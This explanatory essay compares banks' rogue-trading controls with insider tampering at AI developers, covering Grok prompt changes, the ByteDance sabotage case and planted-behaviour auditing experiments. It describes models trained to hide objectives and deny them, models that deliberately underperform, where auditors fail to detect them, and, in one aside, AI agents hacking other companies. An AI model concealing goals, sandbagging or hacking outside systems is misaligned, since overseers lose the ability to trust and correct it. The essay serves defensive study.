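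The largest US banks calculate their capital requirements with both a standardized method and their own models, and must meet the stricter result. Regulators want to replace this with a single calculation (Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* (2026)). Under the proposal of 19 March 2026, these banks would use a standardized formula for operational risk instead of their own models (Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026)).

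*One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) noted that regulators set no deadline for banks to implement the change. On 1 December Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected the final rules before the end of the year, according to Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026). By then the US still hadn't adopted the 2017 formula, nine years after the committee published it.

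### Whether capital can reduce rogue trading

The main objection to relying on capital is that it absorbs losses but doesn't stop traders from causing them. A trader who is hiding a position probably doesn't know the bank's capital requirement and has no reason to care about it.

Capital may not even absorb the loss. To cover the £927 million that Barings lost, the basic indicator approach would have needed an average gross income of:

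£927 million ÷ 15% ≈ £6.2 billion a year

Barings was much smaller than Société Générale, with a draft profit of £102 million for 1994, so a Basel II capital requirement would have been much too small to save it. Société Générale could survive a loss of €4.9 billion, several times the amount that would have destroyed Barings.

Supporters reply that capital requirements pay banks to measure and reduce their losses. This could work, because shareholders usually expect a higher return than lenders do. Suppose capital costs the invented bank eight percentage points a year more than borrowing. The €4.9 billion loss raises its requirement by €1.73 billion for ten years, at an extra cost of:

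€1.73 billion × 8% × 10 ≈ €1.4 billion

That adds 28% to the cost, ignoring interest. If the risk of losing €4.9 billion doesn't make a bank check its traders, the prospect of losing another €1.4 billion probably won't make much difference.

Under the formula, banks have a stronger incentive to reduce small, frequent losses than to prevent a rare disaster. If the same bank permanently cuts its ordinary losses from €100 million to €90 million a year, its capital requirement eventually falls by about €61 million. That saves almost €5 million a year in the cost of capital, on top of the €10 million saved directly.

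This argument also depends on the multiplier. In the EU, the multiplier is always 1, so reducing losses doesn't lower it. Basel II's two simpler methods didn't adjust for past losses either. The argument works best for banks that use their own models or operate in a country that has kept the multiplier.

Regulators can create a more direct incentive by requiring a bank with weak controls to hold extra capital, which they could do even before Basel II. They can act before a loss occurs, but only if they recognize the weakness. The FSA saw UBS's 2008 review and was satisfied with the bank's plans.

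Banks can pass the incentive on to their managers by charging losses to the business that caused them or making it pay for the capital it uses. At least two of the banks in the Basel Committee's 1998 survey penalized managers more heavily for problems that auditors or supervisors found than for those the business reported itself. This is a sensible way to encourage disclosure because, as Power warned, managers might otherwise hide operational losses or classify them as market or credit losses to avoid the cost.

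There seems to be no good study of whether capital requirements reduce operational losses, let alone rogue trading. Bryce, Webb and Adams, in *Internal loss data collection implementation*, interviewed five operational risk consultants at a large British financial institution. The interviews suggested that external influences had driven the growth of operational risk management there. This gives some support to the idea that regulation makes banks attend to operational risk, but five interviews at one institution can't show that losses fell.

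According to Power, internal auditors and other relatively low-status staff gained influence as operational risk became more important in the 1990s. This could also be a benefit, by making control staff less likely to defer to traders. But UBS already had operational risk staff in 2008, and their review didn't prevent Adoboli's losses. UBS is only one bank, though, and nobody can count the rogue traders whom similar staff stopped elsewhere.

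According to ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker*, Canada and Australia both introduced the new approach in early 2023, but only Canada included banks' past losses in the calculation. Researchers could test the effect of this difference by comparing how losses changed in the two countries afterward. They would have to allow for other differences between the banks and for Canadian banks' stronger incentive to underreport losses. They might learn something about routine errors, but with so few large banks in either country, rogue trading is probably too rare for the comparison to show an effect.

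## Unauthorized changes to AI systems: recorded incidents and detection experiments

Some employees of AI developers could do something similar to rogue trading. They may be able to change a chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user's message. Others can interfere with a training run, the computing job that produces a model, or alter the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. No public inquiry into such a change is nearly as detailed as the bank inquiries, and much of the evidence consists of short statements from the developers themselves.

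### Grok's system prompt

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which answers users on his social network X. In February 2025 users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. They could see it because xAI left the prompt open to users. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed that an employee had added the instruction "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", according to Fortune (2025). He said that the employee had come from OpenAI, another AI developer, and had thought the change would help. xAI reversed it once users reported it, according to The Decoder (2025).

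This change may not have been unauthorized in the strict sense. eWeek reported that Babuschkin also said code reviewers had missed it, so it seems to have passed a review. The employee doesn't seem to have hidden anything either, since any user could read the instruction. The change was closer to a bad trade that was honestly recorded than to rogue trading.

A clearer example of an unauthorized change came on 14 May 2025. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, an employee changed the prompt that Grok used for its replies on X, according to BetaNews' *Grok AI was manipulated*. For several hours Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when users had asked about something else. xAI said in a statement, reproduced in part by IT-Online, that the change had directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic and had violated company policy. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's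 xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI also admitted the "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented".

xAI promised additional checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without a review. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on each change. This helps outsiders only if the published text is the one Grok is actually using.

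The replies were public, but the explanation for them depends on xAI's own account. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that the company didn't say how the employee had avoided the review or what had happened to the staff involved. When Grok later questioned the number of people killed in the Holocaust, The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not yet said whether the same change was responsible.

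xAI also had a reason to call the change unauthorized, much as Société Générale had a reason to say that it hadn't known about Kerviel's positions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* pointed out that people had long asked whether Musk or his lieutenants interfered with Grok's answers for political reasons. These were questions, not evidence, and Grok often contradicted Musk's opinions. But if a senior executive had asked for the May change, it could still have bypassed the review, and "unauthorized" would then be a misleading word for it.

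In July 2025 Grok produced racist and antisemitic posts, and xAI reversed changes to its prompt. This time the company had made the changes itself and didn't blame a rogue employee. The episode resembles a bad trade made within a trader's limits. Users can't easily tell an authorized change from an unauthorized one, because in both cases they see only a chatbot behaving strangely. A stricter approval process could have stopped the change in May, but not one that the people in charge want.

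### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with training tasks in a research project. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Intern Fired by TikTok Owner for Sabotaging Its AI Model*, the company said the intern had not affected its commercial projects or its large models. ByteDance also called rumors of losses in the millions of dollars and damage involving more than 8,000 graphics processors "seriously exaggerated", according to NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore*.

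ByteDance then sued the intern, Peking University student Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), its expenses and a public apology. According to TechNode (2024), the company alleged that he had tampered with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources. If those dates are right, ByteDance dismissed him within about three months of the first interference.

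Tian told Bloomberg in October 2026 that he had shut down a program another intern was running to free computing power for other researchers, and admitted that this was wrong. The court had found him in breach of contract and ordered him to forfeit all his wages and pay 500,000 yuan, about 6% of the damages ByteDance sought. These details come from *挑战李飞飞*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. But the Hong Kong newspaper am730, which got the interview through another outlet, reported in *字節跳動實習生涉「模型投毒」被炒 創業估值兩億美元* that Tian had deliberately contaminated other people's training and wanted the computing power for himself.

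The difference matters because people soon notice when a program stops running but may not notice altered code that makes a model slightly worse. A finding of breach of contract is consistent with either version. ByteDance's statement gave few details, so the claim that he tampered with code over two months still rests mainly on the company's word. It is also unclear how ByteDance found out and which controls it changed afterward. TechNode saw the incident as a sign of weak security, since companies often give interns critical roles.

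### A deletion, a theft and a disputed leak

The evidence is stronger for a case in Beijing because two courts considered it. An engineer surnamed Wang worked in a company's department for AI-generated short dramas. In July and August 2024, the company told the department to move its files to new servers and said the department would lose access to the old ones. Wang's old login still worked on 3 September, and he used it to delete the AI games department's files. By the time maintenance staff noticed 17 hours later, the company had lost 89 terabytes of data, including training material and models it had developed.

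Wang claimed he thought the files were useless. Prosecutors found that he had agreed to let an acquaintance run a model on the company's computers, and concluded that he deleted the files to make room for it. In March 2026 a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay about 204,000 yuan, according to 星島頭條's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026). He lost his appeal on 26 June, according to 长江云新闻's *一条代码17小时删掉公司89TB的AI模型及训练数据* (2026).

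Deleting a model is very different from secretly changing how it behaves, and much easier to notice. But Wang got in through an old permission, a weakness banks also have to guard against.

Theft is a separate problem because it leaves the developer's systems working as before. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). The documents described chips and the software that connects them, not model weights. The judge later overturned the espionage convictions but not those for stealing trade secrets, and sentenced Ding to one day less than a year, according to HK01's *前Google工程師「盜取AI商業機密」回中國創業被判監 成美國首例*. Ding had an intern swipe his badge to make it seem he was at work, but he wasn't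 accused of altering anything.

Nor does leaking information change a model. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. It said they had mishandled sensitive information, while they said the company was punishing them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). (OpenAI's AI agents had hacked into other companies that summer, but the agents did that themselves, without an employee secretly altering them.)

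| Incident | Check that failed | How it came to light | Evidence beyond the company's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | Reviewers missed the new instruction | Users read it in the prompt | The instruction was visible, but not who added it or why |
| Grok, May 2025 | An employee got around the review of prompt changes | Users saw strange replies within hours | The replies were public, but not who caused them or how |
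| ByteDance, June and July 2024 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Tian's partial admission and a judgment for breach of contract |
| Beijing company, September 2024 | An old login still worked | Maintenance staff noticed after 17 hours | A criminal conviction, upheld on appeal |

The record of these incidents is very limited. Société Générale's inspectors counted 947 fictitious trades and quoted the emails in which Kerviel explained them away, but outsiders don't know who made the May 2025 change to Grok, what the reviewers could see, or whether anyone had raised concerns before. Four incidents at three companies can't show which checks fail most often. The changes to Grok came to light quickly because users could see their effects, so they are weak evidence of how long a subtler change would last.

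None of these cases is a confirmed example of an employee secretly altering a model's weights to change its behavior. ByteDance's allegations come closest. Researchers have had to plant such changes themselves to test whether anyone could detect them.

### Searching a model for a hidden objective

Investigators cannot check a model's weights by calling a counterparty, as they could with a trade, or by reading them as they would a prompt. A large model has tens of billions of weights, and no single one encodes an instruction such as "favor this politician". Investigators have to work from the model's answers, its internal calculations or the data used to train it.

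*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, tested whether researchers could find a hidden objective in a model. One group trained a model to exploit known flaws in the automated system that scores a model's answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who didn't know the objective, then had to find it. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the teams tried behavioral tests, analysis of the model's training data and tools for examining its internals.

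Three of the four teams succeeded. "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" reports that they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. This suggests that the data helped, but four teams are too few for a statistical comparison. If the data had made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without the data. How the successful teams found the objective is better evidence.

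The result is partly encouraging for a developer that suspects an employee, because the developer, unlike an outside customer, should have the training data. But an employee who made an unauthorized change might have kept the relevant data out of the official records, which the researchers in this experiment had no reason to do.

### A larger test with automated investigators

Human teams are expensive and can't investigate the same model again once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) instead used an AI investigator, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted 14 behaviors in copies of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. The behaviors included flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

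The researchers planted each of 14 behaviors in two ways and trained the models not to confess using two methods, which produced 56 altered models. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and another AI model judged whether any of them was right.

The investigator could always chat with the model. The table shows its success rate with chat alone and with some of the additional tools:

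| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts that made the model write as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model had to use for its answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of test conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal signals to make it more honest | 22.3% |

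Without the helper model, the three text-based methods did no better than chat alone. Tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but did slightly worse than chat alone on the models with the stronger training against confession.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had altered the model. The average across the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer wouldn't know in advance which group an employee's change most resembled, so the 58% figure is a poor guide to the developer's chances of detecting it.

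Repeating the search helps less than the averages imply. If every investigation had an independent 35.5% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed with probability:

1 − 0.645⁴ ≈ 83%

The chances of detection depend on the behavior. With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 60 of 64 runs on a model that withheld information to protect animals, but in only 17 of 64 on a model that deferred to users even when they were wrong. It rarely discovered that a model favored Anthropic's researchers, because it had no reason to claim to be one. When a tool made that model write users' messages, the model invented users from Anthropic, and the investigator followed up the clue. It then found the favoritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

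The investigator sometimes had the evidence but misread it. Petri's summaries directly described one model becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the investigator took this for ordinary flattery. Control staff at Société Générale and UBS made a similar mistake, but nobody in AuditBench gave the investigator false explanations or applied pressure.

### What the success rates leave out

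AuditBench's investigator knew that every model had something to find, and it lost nothing by making nine wrong guesses. A developer checking its own models would usually expect to find nothing, and each false accusation would cost time and could harm an innocent employee. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 model versions contain an unauthorized change, and that an audit catches 58% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the clean versions:

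- **Correct alarms:** 5 × 58% ≈ 3
- **False alarms:** 995 × 5% ≈ 50

Only about one alarm in 18 would be correct. The 5% is invented, and AuditBench can't be used to measure the real figure because it contains no unaltered models for the investigator to clear.

The planted changes may also have been unusually easy or hard to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model on one narrow behavior leaves traces that a more gradual change might not. But a more capable investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 would probably use the tools better. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite *Auditing games for sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment in which investigators who could only question the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

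A newer experiment, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), used a much stronger investigator, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to look for flaws planted in models that estimate a patient's medical risk. It included unaltered models for comparison. GPT-6 Astra could enter patient data and see the resulting estimates, but in the main test it had no access to the models' weights or files.

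The researchers also guarded against cheating. They checked beforehand that altered and unaltered models responded in the same format, so the investigator couldn't use format to tell them apart. They logged every query, used a program to flag attempts to look inside the testing software, and read each flagged attempt. Without these precautions, an investigator might find a planted flaw from clues in the test setup, a method that wouldn't work on a change made by a real employee.

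Medical risk models are still much easier to test systematically than chatbots. They take a fixed set of inputs and return a number, so an investigator can change a patient's age and nothing else. A chatbot accepts almost any text, and a hidden behavior may appear only when a certain kind of person asks about a certain subject.

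## Applying trading controls to prompts, weights and training runs

Investigators often miss behaviors that someone has planted in a model, so AI developers have good reason to control who can plant them. Banks' controls on trades are one guide, but a trade is a single event with another party to it, while a changed prompt or model affects every later conversation. Trading software is a closer equivalent, because one bad change to it can also affect everything that follows.

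### Knight Capital's missing server

Knight Capital, an American broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In late July 2012 it set out to install new code on the eight servers of its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician missed one server, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its case against the firm. Knight didn't have a second technician check the work, and no written procedure required it.

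The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how many shares Power Peg had traded, so the function no longer stopped once it had filled an order, and nobody retested it.

On 1 August the seven updated servers worked properly, while the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had mistakenly sold $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million.

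This was an accident, and nobody hid anything, but the weaknesses were similar to those described in the bank inquiries. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a gross limit of $2 million, but exceeding it didn't stop the router. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven good servers, which started Power Peg on those too.

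The SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" could have prevented the loss, but a second technician who checked only the seven servers on the first technician's list would have missed the eighth. A program that compared the code on all eight would have been more reliable. The SEC also criticized Knight for not reconciling the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

Knight paid $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the first under the SEC's market access rule, according to SEC (2013).

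### European rules for trading software

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) covers investment firms that use algorithms to trade. Unlike most of the guidance on rogue trading, it is law. It requires firms to:

- separate trading desks from risk control and compliance, so that nobody can conceal unauthorized trading
- have a person chosen by senior management review material changes before they go live
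- record when someone changed the software, what the change was, who made it and who approved it
- test algorithms away from the systems that do the real trading
- set limits in advance on what a new algorithm can trade
- reconcile their own trading logs with records from exchanges, brokers and clearing houses
- restrict and monitor the people who have critical access to their systems

Most of this would also suit an AI developer. But the regulation requires a record of both the author and the approver without expressly requiring them to be different people. A developer that copied the rules should add that requirement.

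In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026) published a briefing for national regulators on supervising algorithmic trading, including the use of AI. According to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the briefing isn't binding, and firms don't have to explain departures from it. Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* highlights its warning that a series of small changes can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

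Small changes to a system prompt could add up without triggering a full test. Suppose a developer requires one only if a change affects more than 1% of the chatbot's answers to a set of saved questions. Twenty changes that each affect a different 0.9% would alter 18% of the answers without a full test. Travis Klein stayed below a review threshold at Macquarie in much the same way. The developer can catch the cumulative change by comparing each new prompt with the last fully tested version, not just the previous one.

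### Translating the controls

The table gives one way to translate five banking controls. A fingerprint here is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing one word of a prompt, or one weight, changes the fingerprint.

| Control | System prompt | Model weights | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties | Authors can't release their own prompts | Researchers can use a model but can't replace the stored file | Researchers who design a run can't edit its logs or conduct the final tests |
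| Two-person approval | A second person reads the exact change | A second person approves each new file before release | A second person approves the data, code and scoring rules, and any change during the run |
| Reconciliation | Compare the running prompt with the approved one | Compare the running model with the approved file | Compare the jobs and data the machines processed with the approved plan |
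| Limits | A new prompt reaches only a few users at first | Access to the file expires after a few hours | A cap on computing time and a list of permitted data |
| Block leave | A substitute handles prompt changes | A substitute handles model files | A substitute supervises the run |

### A prompt change from proposal to release

Suppose a company runs a chatbot on 200 servers, all using version 41 of its system prompt. An employee wants to add an instruction for the chatbot to tell users who ask about medicine doses to check the package leaflet.

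1. The author submits the exact wording and a reason, but has no permission to install it.
2. A program puts 2,000 saved questions to the chatbot under both versions. Most have nothing to do with medicine. If the answers about elections change, the new text needs another look.
3. A reviewer from another team reads the two full versions side by side, instead of relying on the author's summary. The reviewer tries some more questions and approves version 42.
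4. The security team's system calculates the fingerprint of version 42 and signs it with a digital key that neither the author nor the reviewer can use. It adds the fingerprint, both names and the time to a log that nobody can edit or delete.
5. The release system, which accepts only signed prompts, installs version 42 on two servers. A day later it installs it on the other 198.
6. Every five minutes, the security team's monitoring program calculates the fingerprint of the prompt on each server and compares it with the log.

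The last step would catch some problems but not others:

| Event | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|
| The release system misses a server | 199 servers match version 42 and one matches version 41 |
| At 3 a.m. an employee adds a political instruction directly to the servers | No match with any approved version |
| The author and the reviewer agree to slip in a harmful instruction | Every server matches |
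| An employee adds text after the point where the program reads the prompt | Every server matches |

To deal with the last problem, the program has to read the text just before it reaches the model. If the program reads the release system's database instead, it compares two copies of the same record, much as Daiwa's inspectors compared Iguchi's books with statements he had forged. Prompts often include changing details such as the date, so the signed version also has to specify what can go in those fields. Otherwise an employee could put an instruction where the date belongs.

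When the program finds a mismatch, the person on duty should restore the last approved version before asking what happened. Staff at UBS and Société Générale usually asked the trader first, and the trader had an explanation ready.

Reconciliation finds only differences from what somebody approved. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that the filters were off for eleven months. A regular comparison with the approved settings would have exposed this on the first day if nobody had approved it, but would have shown a match throughout if somebody had.

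### Weights and training runs

A developer can also record a finished model's fingerprint when it approves the file, then use the fingerprint later to check that nobody has changed the weights. But a server could hold the approved file and still use a different model to answer users.

Anthropic (2026) reported in its October safety roadmap that it had built a prototype, running on its live systems, that checks that answers come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company began digitally signing the text that passes between its internal systems, which has caught one rare, harmless fault. This shows that signing can detect a real discrepancy, but not how well it would work against an employee trying to avoid it.

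Training runs are harder because the weights are supposed to change. Computing time is the closest equivalent of margin, since someone who secretly trains a model has to use processors that the developer pays for. But the amount can be tiny. A run on 10,000 processors for 30 days takes:

10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million processor-hours

If an employee secretly retrains a copy of the model on 64 processors for ten hours, that adds 640 processor-hours, or about 0.009%, to the total, and nobody would notice it in the bill. Société Générale had the same problem when it paid margin for many traders in one combined sum. The developer needs to match each job on its machines with an approved request.

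An employee who alters the data for an approved run uses no extra computing time at all. The developer can fingerprint the approved data and check that the machines read the same files, but this doesn't help if the bad examples were there before approval. Someone has to look at the data, and there is usually too much to read. If an employee has planted 100 examples among 10 million and reviewers read 10,000 at random, the chance that they see even one is about:

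1 − 0.99999^10,000 ≈ 10%

Anthropic did something similar when it checked a representative sample of the data and rewards from the later stages of training against its constitution, the public document that describes how Claude should behave. The company found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so it stopped doing the check routinely. A recent repeat also flagged nothing. This suggests that problems aren't widespread, but a sample could miss a few planted examples. The company could test how well its reviewers catch these by planting some itself and counting how many they find, as banks can do with false trades.

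### What Anthropic has promised

In October 2024, the AI developer Anthropic described controls it planned for more capable models, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026). They included multi-person approval and compulsory review of production code, so that nobody would have permanent, high-level access to the weights. An employee who needed access would have to give a reason, use a hardware security key and get another employee's approval, and the access would be temporary. A later Anthropic report lists two-party authorization and change management among the company's security measures.

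These controls resemble the banks', but their main purpose was to stop outsiders from stealing the weights. In May 2025 Anthropic changed its security standard to exclude "sophisticated insiders" and insiders working for a state. This excludes the people most like Kerviel, who knew his bank's procedures well enough to get around them. The controls may still stop such a person, but the standard didn't require them to.

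Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, recommends that once AI can automate or greatly speed up research, developers should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe. The recommendation specifically includes unauthorized changes to models, and it extends the restrictions to the chief executive. It is meant for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't commit to following it if other developers don't.

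Anthropic aims by 1 January 2027 to keep central records of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behavior by people or AI systems. It describes its roadmap goals as public goals on which it will grade itself, not hard commitments. Records like these would have been useful at Société Générale, where several departments each saw part of the problem.

The policy also refers to a scale of security levels from a 2024 report on protecting model weights by RAND, an American research organization. Anthropic thinks the industry would probably need roughly level 4 for the most dangerous capabilities. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article by attacksurfaceai, puts leading developers at about level 3, which it describes as protecting against criminal groups and insiders but not nation-states. That is a broad estimate from a weak source, and it doesn't establish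 whether an employee could alter a model unnoticed.

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed legal rules under which an unauthorized, deliberate and malicious change to a model's weights would count as a critical safety incident. The wording doesn't cover a secret change to a prompt, which can affect just as many users. It also doesn't cover an employee who changes the weights without permission but means well. Banks don't make that exception, because a trader who breaks a limit to help the bank is still trading without authorization.

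### Where the analogy breaks down

The best argument for borrowing banks' controls is that they don't depend on knowing why someone breaks the rules. A second reviewer can stop a change whether it comes from a political instruction, a careless mistake or a misguided attempt to help. The known AI incidents also involve ordinary failures, such as the bypassed review at xAI and the old login at the Beijing company, and neither company needed new AI research to prevent those.

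The analogy is weaker for detecting a change that has already got through. Unlike a rogue trader, who has to keep replacing false entries and finding cash, someone who has altered a model's weights can leave them alone. The change doesn't become more conspicuous with time, so a developer can't count on finding it eventually.

Block leave therefore reveals less. It could still help if the employee has to reinsert the change whenever the company releases a new model. If releases come every 60 days, a random 14-day absence has about a 23% chance of including one, half its chance of interrupting a trader who has to maintain a false record every 30 days.

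If the employee has hidden the change inside data that the company keeps reusing, the employee does not have to reinsert it, and a substitute covering the employee's leave would find it only by happening to examine the data. Leave is more promising as a control for prompts, which companies may change often, and for long training runs that need daily attention.

A bank that doubts a trade can check it with the exchange or the other party, but nobody outside the developer has an independent record of what the weights should be. An outside body could keep the fingerprint of the approved file, which would prevent the developer from replacing the file unnoticed. But if someone had corrupted the model before approval, the corrupted file would match the fingerprint and pass the check.

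Outsiders can compare the model's answers with a public description of how it should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution. This check is much less precise than an exchange's confirmation that a bank holds 500 contracts, because reasonable people may disagree about whether an answer on abortion or immigration follows a general principle.

Senior people can override the controls in both industries, as Barings' managers did by leaving Leeson in charge of the back office. A chief executive who can dismiss the reviewer may be able to get approval without bypassing the review. European trading rules partly address this problem. They let a firm send an order that its own controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Risk management staff must verify each exception, and a designated person must authorize it.

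An AI developer needs a similar exception, since a harmful prompt may need fixing in the middle of the night. It could let one engineer restore an earlier approved version but require two people for new wording. When executives demand a change, it could automatically send the log to the board or an outside evaluator. This wouldn't stop a determined chief executive, but it would make the change harder to blame on a rogue employee.

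### When AI agents write and review the changes

Two-person approval assumes that a second person checks the first person's work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) says Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company added to its production systems. If another copy of the same model reviews that code, the author and the reviewer aren't independent as two employees are.

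Suppose each copy misses 10 of every 100 harmful changes. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only about one in 100:

10% × 10% = 1%

But copies of a model tend to share blind spots. If each copy misses ten changes in 100, and eight of those are the same, eight will get past both. A different model might have different blind spots, although developers would have to measure this. Human reviewers can share blind spots too, as UBS staff did when they all expected Adoboli's desk to produce breaks.

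An employee might also tell one agent to write a change and another to approve it. The log would show two names, but one person would have controlled both steps, much as Leeson controlled both trading and settlement at Barings. The log should therefore record who instructed each agent, and the author should have no control over the reviewing agent, including its system prompt, which needs the same protection as the chatbot's.

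Having people review every change may be impractical. If agents produce 500 changes a day and each takes ten minutes to review, that is about 83 hours of work a day, enough for more than ten full-time reviewers. Under that pressure, reviewers are likely to start approving changes without reading them properly. It would be better to reserve human approval for changes to prompts, training data, scoring rules, access permissions and the review system itself, and let AI check the rest.

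### The cost to research speed

Researchers learn by trying many things quickly, and most experiments never reach a user. Suppose 200 researchers each start five training runs a week. If a second person spends 15 minutes reviewing each run, the reviews take 250 hours a week, which is full-time work for about six people. The delay may be a bigger problem than the reviewers' time, because a researcher who needs an answer today may have to wait until tomorrow to start the run.

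The European trading rules reduce this burden by treating tests differently from live trading. A developer could similarly let researchers experiment freely on separate machines and require approval only when a model might reach users or help train another model. If 20 of the 1,000 weekly runs need approval, reviewing them takes five hours.

A successful experiment may become the basis of the next product. A trading firm can test an algorithm separately and then install reviewed code, but a model retains the effects of its earlier training. The developer would need to automatically record the data, code and starting weights for every experiment, so that reviewers could examine a model's history before approving it. Recording takes much less work than reviewing, and it doesn't make researchers wait.

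Stronger isolation slows research more than simpler controls do. In May 2026 Anthropic was skeptical that it could move its work to isolated networks within one or two years, and it prioritized a broad set of smaller security improvements. By October it had built prototype environments to test how much productivity it would lose, but its public roadmap doesn't include a figure, so nobody outside the company can judge whether the extra security is worth the slower research. Simple prompt controls are easier to justify because they add minutes or hours to a change that may affect every user.
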